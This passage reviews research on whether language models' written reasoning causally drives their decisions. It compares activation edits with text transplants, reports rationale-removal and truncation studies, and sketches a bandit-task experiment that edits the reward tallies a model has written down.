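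Editing activations had much less effect than transplanting text. Adding a direction that Okcu and colleagues associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing the entire activation at up to 12 tokens redirected the model's choice in at most 20.8 per cent of cases. The comparison favours text, because a transplanted passage can change hundreds of positions. The model's preferred action usually settled about halfway through the reasoning, well before the model committed to it in writing, so the comparison does not show that the model decides only when it writes its conclusion.

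Other experiments suggest that the influence of written reasoning on a model's decisions varies. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), a language model choosing between two actions in simulated household tasks followed a false rationale 81.75 per cent of the time before training and 28.25 per cent afterwards. Removing the trained model's own rationale lowered its accuracy only from 86.5 to 80.75 per cent. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to intervene, shows that simply removing reasoning can give a misleading measure of its influence. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. After controlling for format, the content had a modest effect.

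None of these tasks required learning from a history of rewards, and no published study seems to have edited a reasoning model's tallies in a bandit task. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) uses a procedure that would suit such a study, but applies it to a board game. The procedure deletes the model's stated decision, so that the model has to decide again from the remaining text, and then removes or restores particular parts of the analysis.

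Suppose that in a bandit task, arm 1 has given a reward in 3 of 4 pulls and arm 2 in 1 of 2, and the model has written down both tallies. Researchers could delete the model's conclusion, change the tally for arm 2 to 2 of 2, and leave the record of pulls unchanged. A greedy model that relies on its written tallies would switch to arm 2, while one that uses the record would stay with arm 1. Researchers should also let the model continue writing before it chooses, because it may correct the false tally.
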